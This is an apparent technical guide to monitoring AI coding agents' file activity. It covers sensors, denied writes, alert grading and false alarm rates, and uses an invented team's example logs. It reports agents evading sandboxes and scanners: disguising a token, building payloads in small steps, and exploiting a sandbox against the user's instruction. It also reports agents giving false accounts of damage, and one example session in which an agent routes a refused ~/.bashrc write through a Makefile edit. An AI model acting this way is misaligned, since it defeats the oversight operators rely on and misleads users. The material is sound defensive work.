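AgentBouncer failed to stop five of 20 attempts to write malicious code into `~/.bashrc`, because the model judging the request received the path but not the content. It also added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task. At 1,000 sessions a day, that would add about 13 hours of running time, spread over many machines, and $3.60 each day. The invented team already has fixed rules for its protected paths, so it doesn't need a model to judge each write to them. AgentBouncer would be more useful to a team whose agents work in many unfamiliar environments.

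### Comparing files with a baseline

The remaining method compares files before and after a session instead of recording events. Before the session, a program computes a hash of each listed file, a short value that changes if the content changes. It computes the hashes again afterwards and reports any difference. The hash changes however the content was edited, whether through an ordinary write or a memory-mapped edit.

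The baseline should also include each file's permissions, owner and link target. Making a script executable can affect what runs later without changing the script's content. A list of the files in each protected directory reveals additions and deletions.

A comparison doesn't record refused attempts, since a refused write leaves the file unchanged. It also doesn't show which process made a change, and it misses any change undone before the next comparison. The missing process name is tolerable in a workspace that only one session used, because the team at least knows the session. In a shared package cache, any session that ran between two comparisons could have made the change.

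Hashing time depends on how much data the program reads. Hashing the few dozen protected files in one session's copy takes well under a second. Hashing a 20-gigabyte package cache at one gigabyte per second takes 20 seconds, or more than five and a half hours a day if the team does it after every session. The team therefore compares protected files after each session and uses an audit rule to record who writes to the cache.

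*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to record changes to the workspace as well as commands. The study gave 13 models 716 tasks in disposable workspaces and recorded each command and tool call, along with safety-relevant changes to the workspace. One task asked the agent to handle old build files for a project called `web-preview`. Two available tools seemed suitable, but one moved only that project's files into quarantine, while the other emptied a cache shared with other projects. Both look like reasonable ways to clean up in a list of tool calls, and the record of changes is needed to see that the second tool deleted other people's files.

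In that task, the specification declares that the second tool deletes files. A real workspace has no such declaration, so the team has to measure the actual change. The amount of detail recorded also matters. In another task by Hu and colleagues, a disguised command in a database migration script deleted two tables. A file hash would have shown only that the database had changed, which is expected in a migration. To find the missing tables, someone would need an earlier copy of the database or a check of its contents.

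### macOS and Windows

On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework reports file events with the responsible process and can let a security program allow or refuse an operation. The security program needs special permission from Apple. Refusals by the built-in sandbox, which Claude Code uses through Seatbelt, can appear separately in the system log. Like inotify, a simpler service called FSEvents reports changes without naming a process. It may merge events, and if it loses some, it signals that the directory needs to be scanned again.

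Windows can record successful and failed attempts to access files in its security log, along with the process that made each attempt. An administrator has to turn on file auditing and mark the files or directories to audit, and the log may overwrite old entries when it fills up. Windows also has a directory notification service that reports completed changes, but it doesn't identify the process that made them, and it loses events when its buffer overflows.

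### Comparing the sensors

The table gives the answers for each sensor in its usual form. "Its own" means the sensor records refusals it makes, but not those made by other controls.

| Sensor | Records refused attempts? | Names the process? | Main ways to lose events | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tool log | Its own, plus errors that a command prints | No, only the tool call | Export turned off, crash, shortened output | Very low |
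| inotify | No | No | Full queue, merged events, new subdirectories, memory mapping | Low, but one watch per directory |
| fanotify | Its own | Yes | Full queue, access through another mount, memory mapping | Low for notifications, but programs wait for permission decisions |
| Linux audit system | Yes, if a rule matches the call and the error | Yes | Full queue, missing rules | Grows with the number of rules |
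| Landlock audit records | Its own | Yes | Logging off for later programs, full audit queue | Low, but needs Linux 6.15 |
| eBPF, as in Agent-Warden | No, by design | Yes | Full buffer, io_uring, memory mapping | 0.2% to 3.5% more running time |
| AgentBouncer | Its own | Yes, with the tool call | Calls that its filter does not cover | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task |
| File comparison | No | No | Changes reversed before the next check | Time to read every listed file |
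| macOS Endpoint Security | Its own; the system log can show sandbox refusals | Yes | Full queue | Low for notifications, but programs wait for permission decisions |
| Windows file auditing | Yes, if failure auditing is on | Yes | Unmarked files, overwritten entries | Grows with the number of audited files |

The invented team, which runs its agents on Linux, uses three of these sensors. Audit rules record refusals and writes to the shared cache, a file comparison at the end of each session finds completed changes to protected paths, and the tool log shows what the agent was doing at the time. The sensors tend to fail under different conditions, so if a burst of events overflows the audit queue, the comparison still finds any change that remains on disk. The team must also check regularly that all three are running.

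### A minimal event record

Each sensor uses its own format, so the team converts events into a common record. The table lists its fields, with the values for the `make setup` write.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 14:02:31.482 UTC, event 318 | Puts events in order and reveals gaps |
| Session | Session 0417, repair a failing test | Connects the event to a task and its proposed change |
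| Tool call | Call 1, `make setup` | Shows which request led to the write |
| Process | ID 48213, started 14:02:31, `/usr/bin/cp` | Identifies the program that tried to write |
| Parent process | ID 48190, `/bin/sh` | Helps trace the write back to the setup script |
| Operation | Create | Separates creating, changing, renaming and deleting |
| Requested and resolved path | `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, and its full location on disk | Shows whether a link led somewhere else |
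| Result | Refused, `EROFS` | Keeps the original error so that nobody has to reconstruct it |
| Control | Read-only mount in the sandbox | Identifies what refused the write |
| Content before and after | No file before, no file after | Shows whether anything changed and allows comparison between sessions |
| Sensor and rule version | Linux audit, rules version 12 | Explains why the event appears and what the sensor could record that day |

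The record includes the process's start time because Linux reuses process IDs. After a completed write, the content field holds the old and new hashes. The team can also keep a copy of short files such as `~/.bashrc`, since AgentBouncer could not reliably judge writes to those files from the path alone.

No single sensor records every field. The audit system records the process and the error but not the tool call, which is in the tool log. The tool log usually omits the process. Matching the two by time alone becomes unreliable when many sessions run at once, so the team gives each concurrent session on a machine its own user ID. This ID appears in the audit record, and the team keeps a table of which session used each ID and when.

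Within a session, an event can also be matched to the wrong tool call. For example, a command can leave a process running in the background after the agent has moved on. AgentSentinel wrongly blocked 36 harmless tool calls in the attack-free runs, and in 29 of those cases it had checked an event against an out-of-date tool call. The converter should follow the chain of parent processes where it can, and leave the tool call blank if the match is uncertain.

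### Storage the agent cannot write to

The system should move file activity records out of the session's reach as soon as possible. The audit daemon runs on the host machine, outside the containers where the agents work, and sends its records to a separate log server. The account it uses there can add records but cannot change or delete existing ones. If the connection fails, the daemon stores new records in a directory on the host that no container can open.

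Joos and Pradel use a similar separation. Their monitor and the agent program run outside the container where the untrusted tools work, so the tools cannot modify or turn off the monitor.

The tool log is harder to protect because the agent program produces it. The invented team runs the whole program inside the session's container, so anything that takes control of the program could send false records or stop sending them, though it could not erase records already on the server. The team treats the tool log as context and relies on the host's records to establish which files changed. The host also stores the baseline for the file comparison and runs the comparison after the session's last process has ended.

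Sequence numbers make missing records visible. For stronger protection, the server can include in each record a hash of the previous one. The team can then detect whether an old record was changed or removed, provided it keeps a recent hash where an attacker with access to the server can't alter it.

Agents should not be able to read the log either. Commands and their output can contain passwords, and a copied `~/.bashrc` may hold access keys. Fattha and colleagues found searches of `/tmp`, which show that an agent can come across such files without looking for them. The converter removes known secrets before it sends a record, and only the people who investigate alerts can open the stored copies of files.

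## What a denied write shows about an agent

The audit record from session 0417 shows that `/usr/bin/cp` tried to create `.git/hooks/pre-commit` and failed. Every denied write likewise shows that a process in the session tried a named operation on a named path and failed.

The record of a denied write doesn't show what caused the attempt. The model may have chosen the path, a build tool may have tried it as a routine step, or malicious text in a file may have led the model to try it. The record also doesn't show the purpose of the write or whether the agent achieved the same result another way during the session.

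A reviewer can often narrow down where the path in a denied write came from. If the path appears in the tool call, the model wrote it, perhaps copying it from something it had read. If it doesn't, the chain of parent processes usually leads to the script that set the path. The reviewer should then compare that script with the team's template, because the agent could have edited the script earlier in the session.

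The agent's own explanation needs checking too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. Right after erasing a file, one agent said that no problems had occurred.

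The model took a wrong action in 130 of the same reports and failed to follow instructions in 56, while planted instructions played a part in only 21. People rarely report harmless denied writes, so these proportions are a rough guide and won't match a log of denials, but they are a reason to look for a mistake before assuming an attack.

### Ordinary causes

When a Git merge or checkout fails on a protected file, Git prints `unable to unlink old`, because it deletes the old version before writing the new one. On Linux the message ends with "Read-only file system". If a developer makes a harmless change to `.husky/` on the main branch, every session that merges the change can produce this refusal. Refusals on one path across many sessions therefore suggest a shared cause, such as a recent commit.

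The sandbox's own placeholder files can also cause refusals. According to Anthropic, if a killed session leaves one behind, each later session makes it read-only again at startup. Saving a permission choice in that file then fails, even if the killed session ended days ago. The command `claude doctor` lists the leftover files. The invented team gives each session a new copy of the repository, so it should have this problem only if a placeholder gets into the template.

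Some error messages look like denied writes but don't involve files. On macOS, a program that can't make a direct network connection from the sandbox may report "Operation not permitted". Bubblewrap can give the same error when it fails to start inside an unprivileged container, and then every sandboxed command fails before it tries to write anything. The team runs its sessions in containers, so a sudden rise in this message may come from a faulty sandbox setup. The audit record includes the system call and the path, which distinguish these cases.

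### Denied commands and denied writes

When a write is denied, the kernel can record the exact operation and path, although the model may never have mentioned either. When a command is denied, a permission rule rejects its text before it starts, so the record is good evidence of what the model proposed but poor evidence of what the command would have done.

A refused call to a built-in editing tool falls between the two, because the model named the path but the agent program never tried to write there.

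Zhong and colleagues compared early 2026 versions of six agent programs. The table lists each program's defaults. "Fallback" means that if a command fails in the sandbox, the program offers to rerun it without the sandbox.

| Agent program | Built-in tools writing outside the project | Default rules on command text | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
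| Codex CLI | Refuses | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

A count of denials means something different in each program, so comparing OpenCode and Cursor by that count would mostly compare their designs. OpenCode has no sandbox, so its own denials are all rejected commands or tool calls. Cursor has no default rules on command text and lets its built-in tools write outside the project, so its denials come mainly from the sandbox.

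A denied command also doesn't show that the agent failed to produce the intended effect, because another command may have the same effect without matching the rule. Filters on command text contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. The gap between built-in tools and the shell was involved in 77, including some of those 52.

After a denied command, the hypothetical team checks whether the path the command would have affected has changed. After a denied write, the team can be more confident that other commands in the same sandbox couldn't make the same write, because the same kernel rule applies to them, so it focuses on routes outside the sandbox.

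### Damage alongside refusals

Denied writes can draw attention away from the files an agent did change. On 21 October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak filed issue 10077 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. According to Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, Claude Code had run a recursive delete from the root of the filesystem on his Ubuntu system. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, while the command deleted every file the user owned.

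Ordinary file ownership had blocked deletes in the system directories, and the damage was to files it did not protect. A monitor that counted refusals would have raised an alert, but the alert would have listed only files that survived. Docker's account is second-hand and supports its sales pitch, but the behavior it describes is familiar, since a recursive delete normally continues past files it cannot remove.

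When a command that works through many files is denied a write, the team should list the files it did change. The audit rules don't cover source files, but the proposed change will include any deletions in `src/`.

An agent may also do serious damage without triggering a refusal. Willison (2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about Codex unexpectedly deleting files, which happened most often when users had given it full access and turned off its sandbox. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The user's account had permission to delete those files, so the kernel was unlikely to block the deletion.

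### What happens after a refusal

A denied write can have many causes, so a reviewer usually learns more from what the agent does next. It may stop, ask for permission, retry the write or try another method.

If an agent stops after a denied write, its behavior is consistent with meeting an ordinary obstacle, but it is weak evidence about the model. The model may have accepted the limit, or a script may have hidden the error so that the model never received it.

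An agent program's design can cause it to ask for permission. In a test of 112 routine file tasks by Zhong and colleagues, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code. Codex ran commands in its sandbox first and, when the sandbox blocked one, asked the user and ran it again. A model's request to retry a command outside the sandbox can also look like a repeated attempt. If an administrator has turned off such retries, Claude Code ignores the request and runs the command inside the sandbox again, which can produce an identical refusal.

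Repeated attempts are common in harmless work. In the same test, which contained no attacks, Gemini CLI averaged 2.9 calls per task, and 5.7 on tasks with symbolic links, because it retried failed attempts to reach files.

An agent that tries a different method after a denied write deserves more attention, especially if it conceals what the new attempt does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying.

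In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked participants to submit results to GitHub. No attacker had planted those instructions. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked an attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model disguised the token so that the scanner would miss it, and said so in its comments to the user.

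A team that switches to a more persistent model may therefore find that its old refusals no longer end the matter.

A reviewer can learn more from a refused write by checking what the agent does next. Suppose that ordinary scripts cause a refusal under `.git/hooks` in 40 sessions a day, and that one more session is refused while following planted instructions to write there. Based on the refusal alone, each session has a 1 in 41 chance of being the hijacked one. If the hijacked session then tries another method, and only one of the ordinary sessions does too, the chance rises to 1 in 2 for each of those two. The reviewer still needs to read both, but can leave the other 39 for later.

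### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Software can take earlier actions into account too. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor that gives every file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and passes the label on when data moves. Their example has a sensitive inventory, a harmless report, and a rule that the agent may upload only Public files:

1. The agent uploads the report. Its label is Public, so Tether allows this.
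2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows the copy and changes the report's label to Sensitive.
3. The agent runs the upload command from step 1 again, and Tether denies it.

The first and third commands are identical. A reviewer who saw only the denied command would need to find the copy in step 2 to explain the refusal.

Tether checks a command by running it in a temporary layer over the filesystem, tracing its system calls and holding its network requests. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, including read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards the changes, so a denial in Tether means the command ran but its file changes never reached the real system.

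Tether keeps a state *S*, made up of the files' labels, the agent's privilege level and a label for the data the agent has read. For each action *a*:

- next state = δ(*S*, *a*) if the policy allows the action
- next state = *S* if the policy denies it

Here δ is the rule that updates the labels and the privilege level. A denied action leaves the state unchanged, so a failed attempt cannot weaken later checks. However, this also means Tether is in the same state after ten refusals as after none. Its rules can follow sensitive data through many steps, but they cannot respond to repeated denied attempts, so the invented team would have to count refusals separately.

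Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One is that no allowed sequence of actions, however long, changes a protected system path unless the policy exempts that path. Another is that once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data, it cannot gain higher privileges. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into actions correctly. Testing exposed gaps in that translation. In a small exercise with an attacking agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

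In replays of recorded sessions from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file such as `/etc/passwd` though the task hadn't asked it to, sometimes while installing a package. At the same rates, Tether would block about 47 of the invented team's harmless sessions each day, 31 of them for unrequested edits. Even when a monitor has a record of earlier actions, an unexpected write it blocks on a protected path is often part of ordinary work.

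For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran the same sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions. With the Tether policy as written instructions, auto mode blocked only 3.5% of harmless sessions but missed about one attack in nine.

The perfect score for attacks warrants some caution. The main test left out sessions with background processes or database operations, which Tether does not yet model. It also left out attacks that depend on the meaning of permitted changes, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy using benchmark sessions, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

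OpenAI chose a monitor that reviews a whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no detection or false alarm rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay. The result supports watching for persistence, but the invented team can't use it to estimate how many sessions a day such a monitor would pause.

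### Whether to tell the agent why

A clear explanation of a denied write can prevent wasted work, especially when a script has hidden the error from the model. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, records the path, operation and result of each denied access. It shows this record to both the agent and the user, so the agent can find the cause of a failure and adapt.

Their main experiment indirectly supports this. It used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. When YoloFS listed the file changes after each command, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. Without YoloFS, it ran the harmful command in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. But this feedback described completed changes, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of explaining refusals.

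Explaining a refusal can also help the agent get past it, sometimes by design. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a network connection, the command's result includes the name of the host. In auto mode, Anthropic says, Claude then adds that host to its request and runs the command again, subject to review by a second model. This saves time when the host is harmless, but it relies on the second model to catch hosts that aren't.

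The authentication token case shows the danger more clearly. OpenAI warns that a model working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and exploit them. If a refusal message identified the exact pattern that triggered it, the model would learn those blind spots faster, and someone could plant instructions for it to use what it learned.

How much to tell an agent about a denied write depends on the type of control that blocked it. Explaining a fixed rule on a path carries little risk, since the error message usually names the path already and the rule holds however the agent writes the file. Explaining a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns is riskier, because the agent could use the details to avoid detection. For path rules, the hypothetical team therefore tells the agent which path it may not change, that the restriction is deliberate, and that it should describe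 any necessary change in its proposal. For scanners, the team reports only that a check stopped the action.

Clear notices also make later events easier to interpret. If the agent tries the same path again after receiving one, the reviewer can rule out that it mistook the refusal for a temporary fault, so the team logs the text of each notice.

### Three logs from the invented team

The team grades each conclusion by its evidence. A conclusion is "established" if the records show it directly, "probable" if several records support it and the reviewer has checked the most likely alternative, and "possible" if it fits the records but so does another explanation.

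**Session 0417: repair a failing test**

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:31 | The agent runs `make setup` | Command starts |
| 14:02:31 | `cp` tries to create `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Refused, `EROFS` |
| 14:02:33 | `make setup` ends | Reports success |
| 14:02:41 | The agent runs the failing test | Completed |
| 14:09:12 | The team compares files after the session | Protected files and setup script unchanged |

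The repository's own setup script made the attempt, because the parent processes lead to that script and it still matches the template. The model was probably not targeting the hook, because the repository's instructions included running `make setup` and none of the model's later actions involved that directory. The reviewer closes the case and asks for a setup option that skips the hook.

**Session 0588: bring a branch up to date**

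| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | The agent runs `git merge origin/main` | Command starts |
| 10:15:03 | `git` tries to delete `.husky/pre-commit` | Refused, `EROFS` |
| 10:15:20 | The agent asks to rerun the merge outside the sandbox | Runs inside again, because retries are off |
| 10:15:21 | `git` tries to delete the same file | Refused, `EROFS` |
| 10:15:48 | `sh` tries to write the main branch's version to that path | Refused, `EROFS` |
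| 10:16:30 | The agent reports that the merge is incomplete | Session ends |

The first two refusals are an ordinary result of the merge. Four other sessions that merged the same commit also met the first refusal, so it was not caused by a problem peculiar to this session. The third is different because the model had switched to a second method and named the protected file in its own command. It was probably trying to finish the merge, since it used the main branch's version of the file and then reported the failure.

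The remaining possibility is that the new version of `.husky/pre-commit` is itself malicious. The session log can't show whether it is, so the reviewer reads the commit that changed the file.

**Session 0733: upgrade a date library**

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:40:10 | The agent reads `docs/migration.md` | Completed |
| 16:40:32 | `sh` tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc` | Refused, `EROFS` |
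| 16:40:50 | `python3` tries to add the same line | Refused, `EROFS` |
| 16:41:25 | The agent edits `Makefile` so that `make setup` adds the line | Completed |
| 16:44:03 | The agent proposes its changes | Waiting for review |

Both direct writes failed, and the `Makefile` edit succeeded. The same line appears in all three tool calls, so the model was probably seeking the same effect by a permitted route. The boundary protected the session's own `~/.bashrc`, but if a developer accepts the proposal and runs `make setup`, the line will end up in the developer's startup file.

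Someone may have planted the instruction. The line also appears in `docs/migration.md`, but legitimate upgrade guides sometimes ask readers to add a setting to their shell startup file. The reviewer needs to find out what the line does and who added it to the guide. Until then, the team blocks the proposal. The `Makefile` edit would not have raised an alert by itself because the team had marked that file "record only". The reviewer found the edit by reading on from the two refusals.

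## Deciding who gets which alert

Sessions 0417, 0588 and 0733 contain six denied writes in total. If the invented team sent an alert for each one, a reviewer would receive six alerts, and none would cover the most important event, the `Makefile` edit in session 0733. The team therefore sends alerts about whole sessions and grades them before anyone reads them.

### Grouping and grading

The log server groups all events from one session into one case, so repeated refusals produce a single alert that lists each attempt in order. It also merges cases that share a cause, so if the setup script causes the same refusal in 40 sessions, one person receives one case listing all 40. A session stays out of the merged case if it contains any other refusal or a change to a protected path, because a hijacked session could otherwise go unnoticed among the harmless ones.

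The server then grades each case by three things:

1. **Path.** A refused write to a path marked "block and alert" starts as routine. A refused write to a path marked "block" starts as record only.
2. **Outcome.** A completed change to either kind of path makes the case urgent, because the boundary has failed and another program may already be using the altered file.
3. **Sequence.** The case moves up one grade if the agent tries a different method after a refusal, or puts the refused content into a writable file. Repeating the same call doesn't count, since agents often do that in harmless work.

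Session 0417 is therefore "routine". Session 0588 starts as "record only", because the team marked `.husky/` "block", and becomes "routine" when the agent tries a second method. Session 0733 starts as "routine" and moves up to the next grade, "same day".

Research on ordinary network security supports looking at combinations of events. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked the alerts in eight datasets that mixed attacks with harmless activity. They scored each ranking by the probability that a real alert came above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the severity level each rule's author had chosen averaged 0.72. Ranking by the number of different rules that fired on the same machine in a one-hour window averaged 0.87, and a weighted mix of five measures reached 0.92 on datasets not used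 to tune it.

The dataset closest to the team's own records came from 44 Linux servers at a real company, where six rules on system calls raised 15,060 alerts in a week. The number of different rules triggered separated a simulated attack from normal work almost perfectly, while severity level did no better than chance. The other datasets all used simulated users, and the attacks were multi-step intrusions. A mistaken agent may do all its damage in one step, so the team treats a completed change as urgent even when it is the only event in the session.

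### Recipients, responses and deputies

Each alert should go to someone who can do something about its cause. A repository maintainer can repair a setup script, for example, but may not be able to revoke a stolen credential.

| Grade | Example | Recipient | Deputy | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | `.git/config` has changed by the end of a session | Security engineer on call | Second engineer on call | Hold the proposal, revoke the session's credentials and keep its container |
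| Same day | Session 0733 | Reviewer on duty | Repository maintainer | Hold the proposal |
| Routine | Session 0417 | Repository maintainer | Another maintainer | Add a note to the proposal |
| Record only | A refused write to `CLAUDE.md` | Nobody | Nobody | Store the events |
| Sensor fault | No audit records from one host | Platform engineer | Reviewer on duty | Start no new sessions on that host and hold recent proposals |

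If an urgent change affects something outside the session's container, such as the monitor's settings, the server also stops new sessions on that host.

Assigning an alert to a named recipient does not ensure that anyone acts on it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a 2013 case in which attackers placed malware in the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A detection tool raised an alarm, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed it to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off.

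The hypothetical team therefore follows two rules. Whoever hands off a case stays responsible for it until the next person accepts it. If nobody accepts an urgent case within 15 minutes, the server contacts the deputy and then the engineers' manager.

The second rule is that automatic responses stay on. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security teams avoid them because a false alarm could interrupt the business. Holding one agent's proposal is much less disruptive, since a false alarm only delays a single change until someone reads the case.

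### When a sensor goes silent

A failed sensor sends no file events, so rules triggered by events can't detect the failure. So once a minute, each of the team's sensors sends a heartbeat, a short message to show that it is still running. The log server raises an alert after three missed heartbeats. The alert has to come from the server because a host that has crashed or lost its connection can't report the problem.

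A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, and an audit daemon can run with no rules loaded. So the server also checks that each finished session has a tool log, a file comparison result and the current version of the audit rules. If any of these is missing, the platform engineer gets an alert, even if every heartbeat arrived.

An analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said his team similarly asks what has changed when a customer's server goes quiet, and that sometimes the customer hadn't known of any change. The hypothetical team holds proposals from the affected period until it has run the missing file comparisons. These can reveal completed changes but not refused attempts, so the team keeps the case open and notes what it can no longer find out.

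### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of sessions that contain a violation. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship:

share real = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all sessions that contain a violation and produce an alert. The bottom line adds the share that produce an alert without containing a violation.

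For this calculation, a violation is a completed change to a path marked "block and alert", or a deliberate attempt to make one. The setup script's refused write therefore counts as a false alarm, even though the audit rule matched it correctly.

Suppose one of the day's 1,000 sessions contains a violation. A looser rule alerts on every refusal at these paths, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. On average, it produces 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 real alerts and 0.02 × 999 ≈ 20 false ones. A stricter rule alerts only after a completed change or a second method, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

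| Daily average | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| False alerts | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| All alerts | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| Share real | 4% | 29% |
| Review time at ten minutes an alert | 3 hours 29 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Missed violations | One every 10 days | One every 5 days |

The stricter rule saves three hours of review a day but misses twice as many violations. If the looser rule flags every session that the stricter one does, its 18 extra alerts a day include an average of 0.1 real violations. The team would then spend about 30 hours of review on each additional violation it found.

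That may be worthwhile for `.github/workflows/`, where a successful change could expose the build server's credentials, but it is hard to justify for every path. The team therefore uses the stricter rule to decide when to interrupt someone and puts the remaining refusals in the maintainers' routine list. Merging the listed cases that have the same cause should reduce review time considerably.

Reducing false alarms increases the share of alerts that are real much more than raising sensitivity does. With the looser rule, perfect sensitivity would raise the share only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 8.3%. All these figures depend on a base rate the team has to guess. If violations occur only once every ten days, fewer than one in 200 of the looser rule's alerts will be real. The sensitivities are also assumptions until seeded tests provide estimates.

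Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. If the detection rate fell to 70% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, 58% of alarms would still be real.

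Axelsson's rates are per record and the team's are per session, so they can look very different. A rule that wrongly flagged one request in a million would produce 28 false alarms a day at the earlier estimate of 28 million file, process and network requests a day. Before comparing a product's false alarm rate with its own, the team needs to know whether the product's rate is per record, per session or per some other unit.

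### What false alarms do to reviewers

People who receive too many alerts, most of them false, tend to stop examining them carefully, a problem known as alert fatigue. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate false alarms only if they made up no more than about half of all alarms. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that even half was too many. Both of the team's rules exceed Axelsson's limit of one half. To meet that limit at 80% sensitivity, the stricter rule could raise a false alarm in no more than about one clean session in 1,250.

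*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still counts low base rates among the main causes of alert fatigue. Hospitals have a similar problem. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 who work in security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate for his own centre. Most of the false alarms were what another analyst called benign triggers, where the rule had worked as written but the activity had a legitimate reason. One company set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a "drop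 table", apparently a piece of folding furniture, because that is also a database command.

An earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider false alarms a serious problem. The disagreement may come partly from whether people count benign triggers as false alarms. The hypothetical team records the two types separately because a faulty rule needs rewriting, while a benign trigger often calls for a change to whatever caused it, such as the setup script.

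More context can also prevent wasted reviews. Analysts at one centre in the study investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Anyone who changes the invented team's repository template or sandbox settings must tell the reviewer on duty beforehand.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether analysts understand the alarms they close. Twelve analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC) reviewed six cases built from real alarms there. They judged correctly whether an alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

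The study covers one centre and few people, but its result matters to any team that turns closed cases into permanent exceptions. A reviewer can correctly judge a refusal harmless but misidentify its cause. The invented team asks reviewers to cite the record supporting their decision, such as a match between the setup script and the template. Each alert includes that comparison, the task, the tool call, the parent processes and a count of other sessions with the same refusal.

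### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI runs over the coding agents its own staff use. By March 2026, the monitor had operated for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of agent sessions). It covered 99.9% of traffic, and most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed sessions after they ended and gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level. Serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

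About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, roughly six or seven a day, which went to the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level. At the same rate of moderate alerts, the invented team would receive at most one every ten days.

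However, OpenAI's monitor reads the full conversation, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and their outputs, while the team's alert rules mainly use file events. Tarre describes an agent that received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted approach. File records alone might show only one refusal followed by ordinary writes. Transcripts can also be incomplete, as the `make setup` write showed.

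The low number of alerts doesn't prove that violations were rare. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real work.

Closed cases should also go to whoever writes the agents' instructions. In the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI found that its developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour. Revising the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

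### Suppression rules

A suppression rule stops alerts in specified circumstances. Suppose `make setup` causes routine alerts and the team can't change it for another month. The quickest rule to write would ignore every event under `.git/hooks` while that command runs. But if an agent had edited the `Makefile` earlier in the session, the command might do something different, and the rule would still suppress the alert.

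A safer rule describes the harmless event closely:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suppresses | Alerts when the boundary refuses an attempt by `cp` to create `.git/hooks/pre-commit` |
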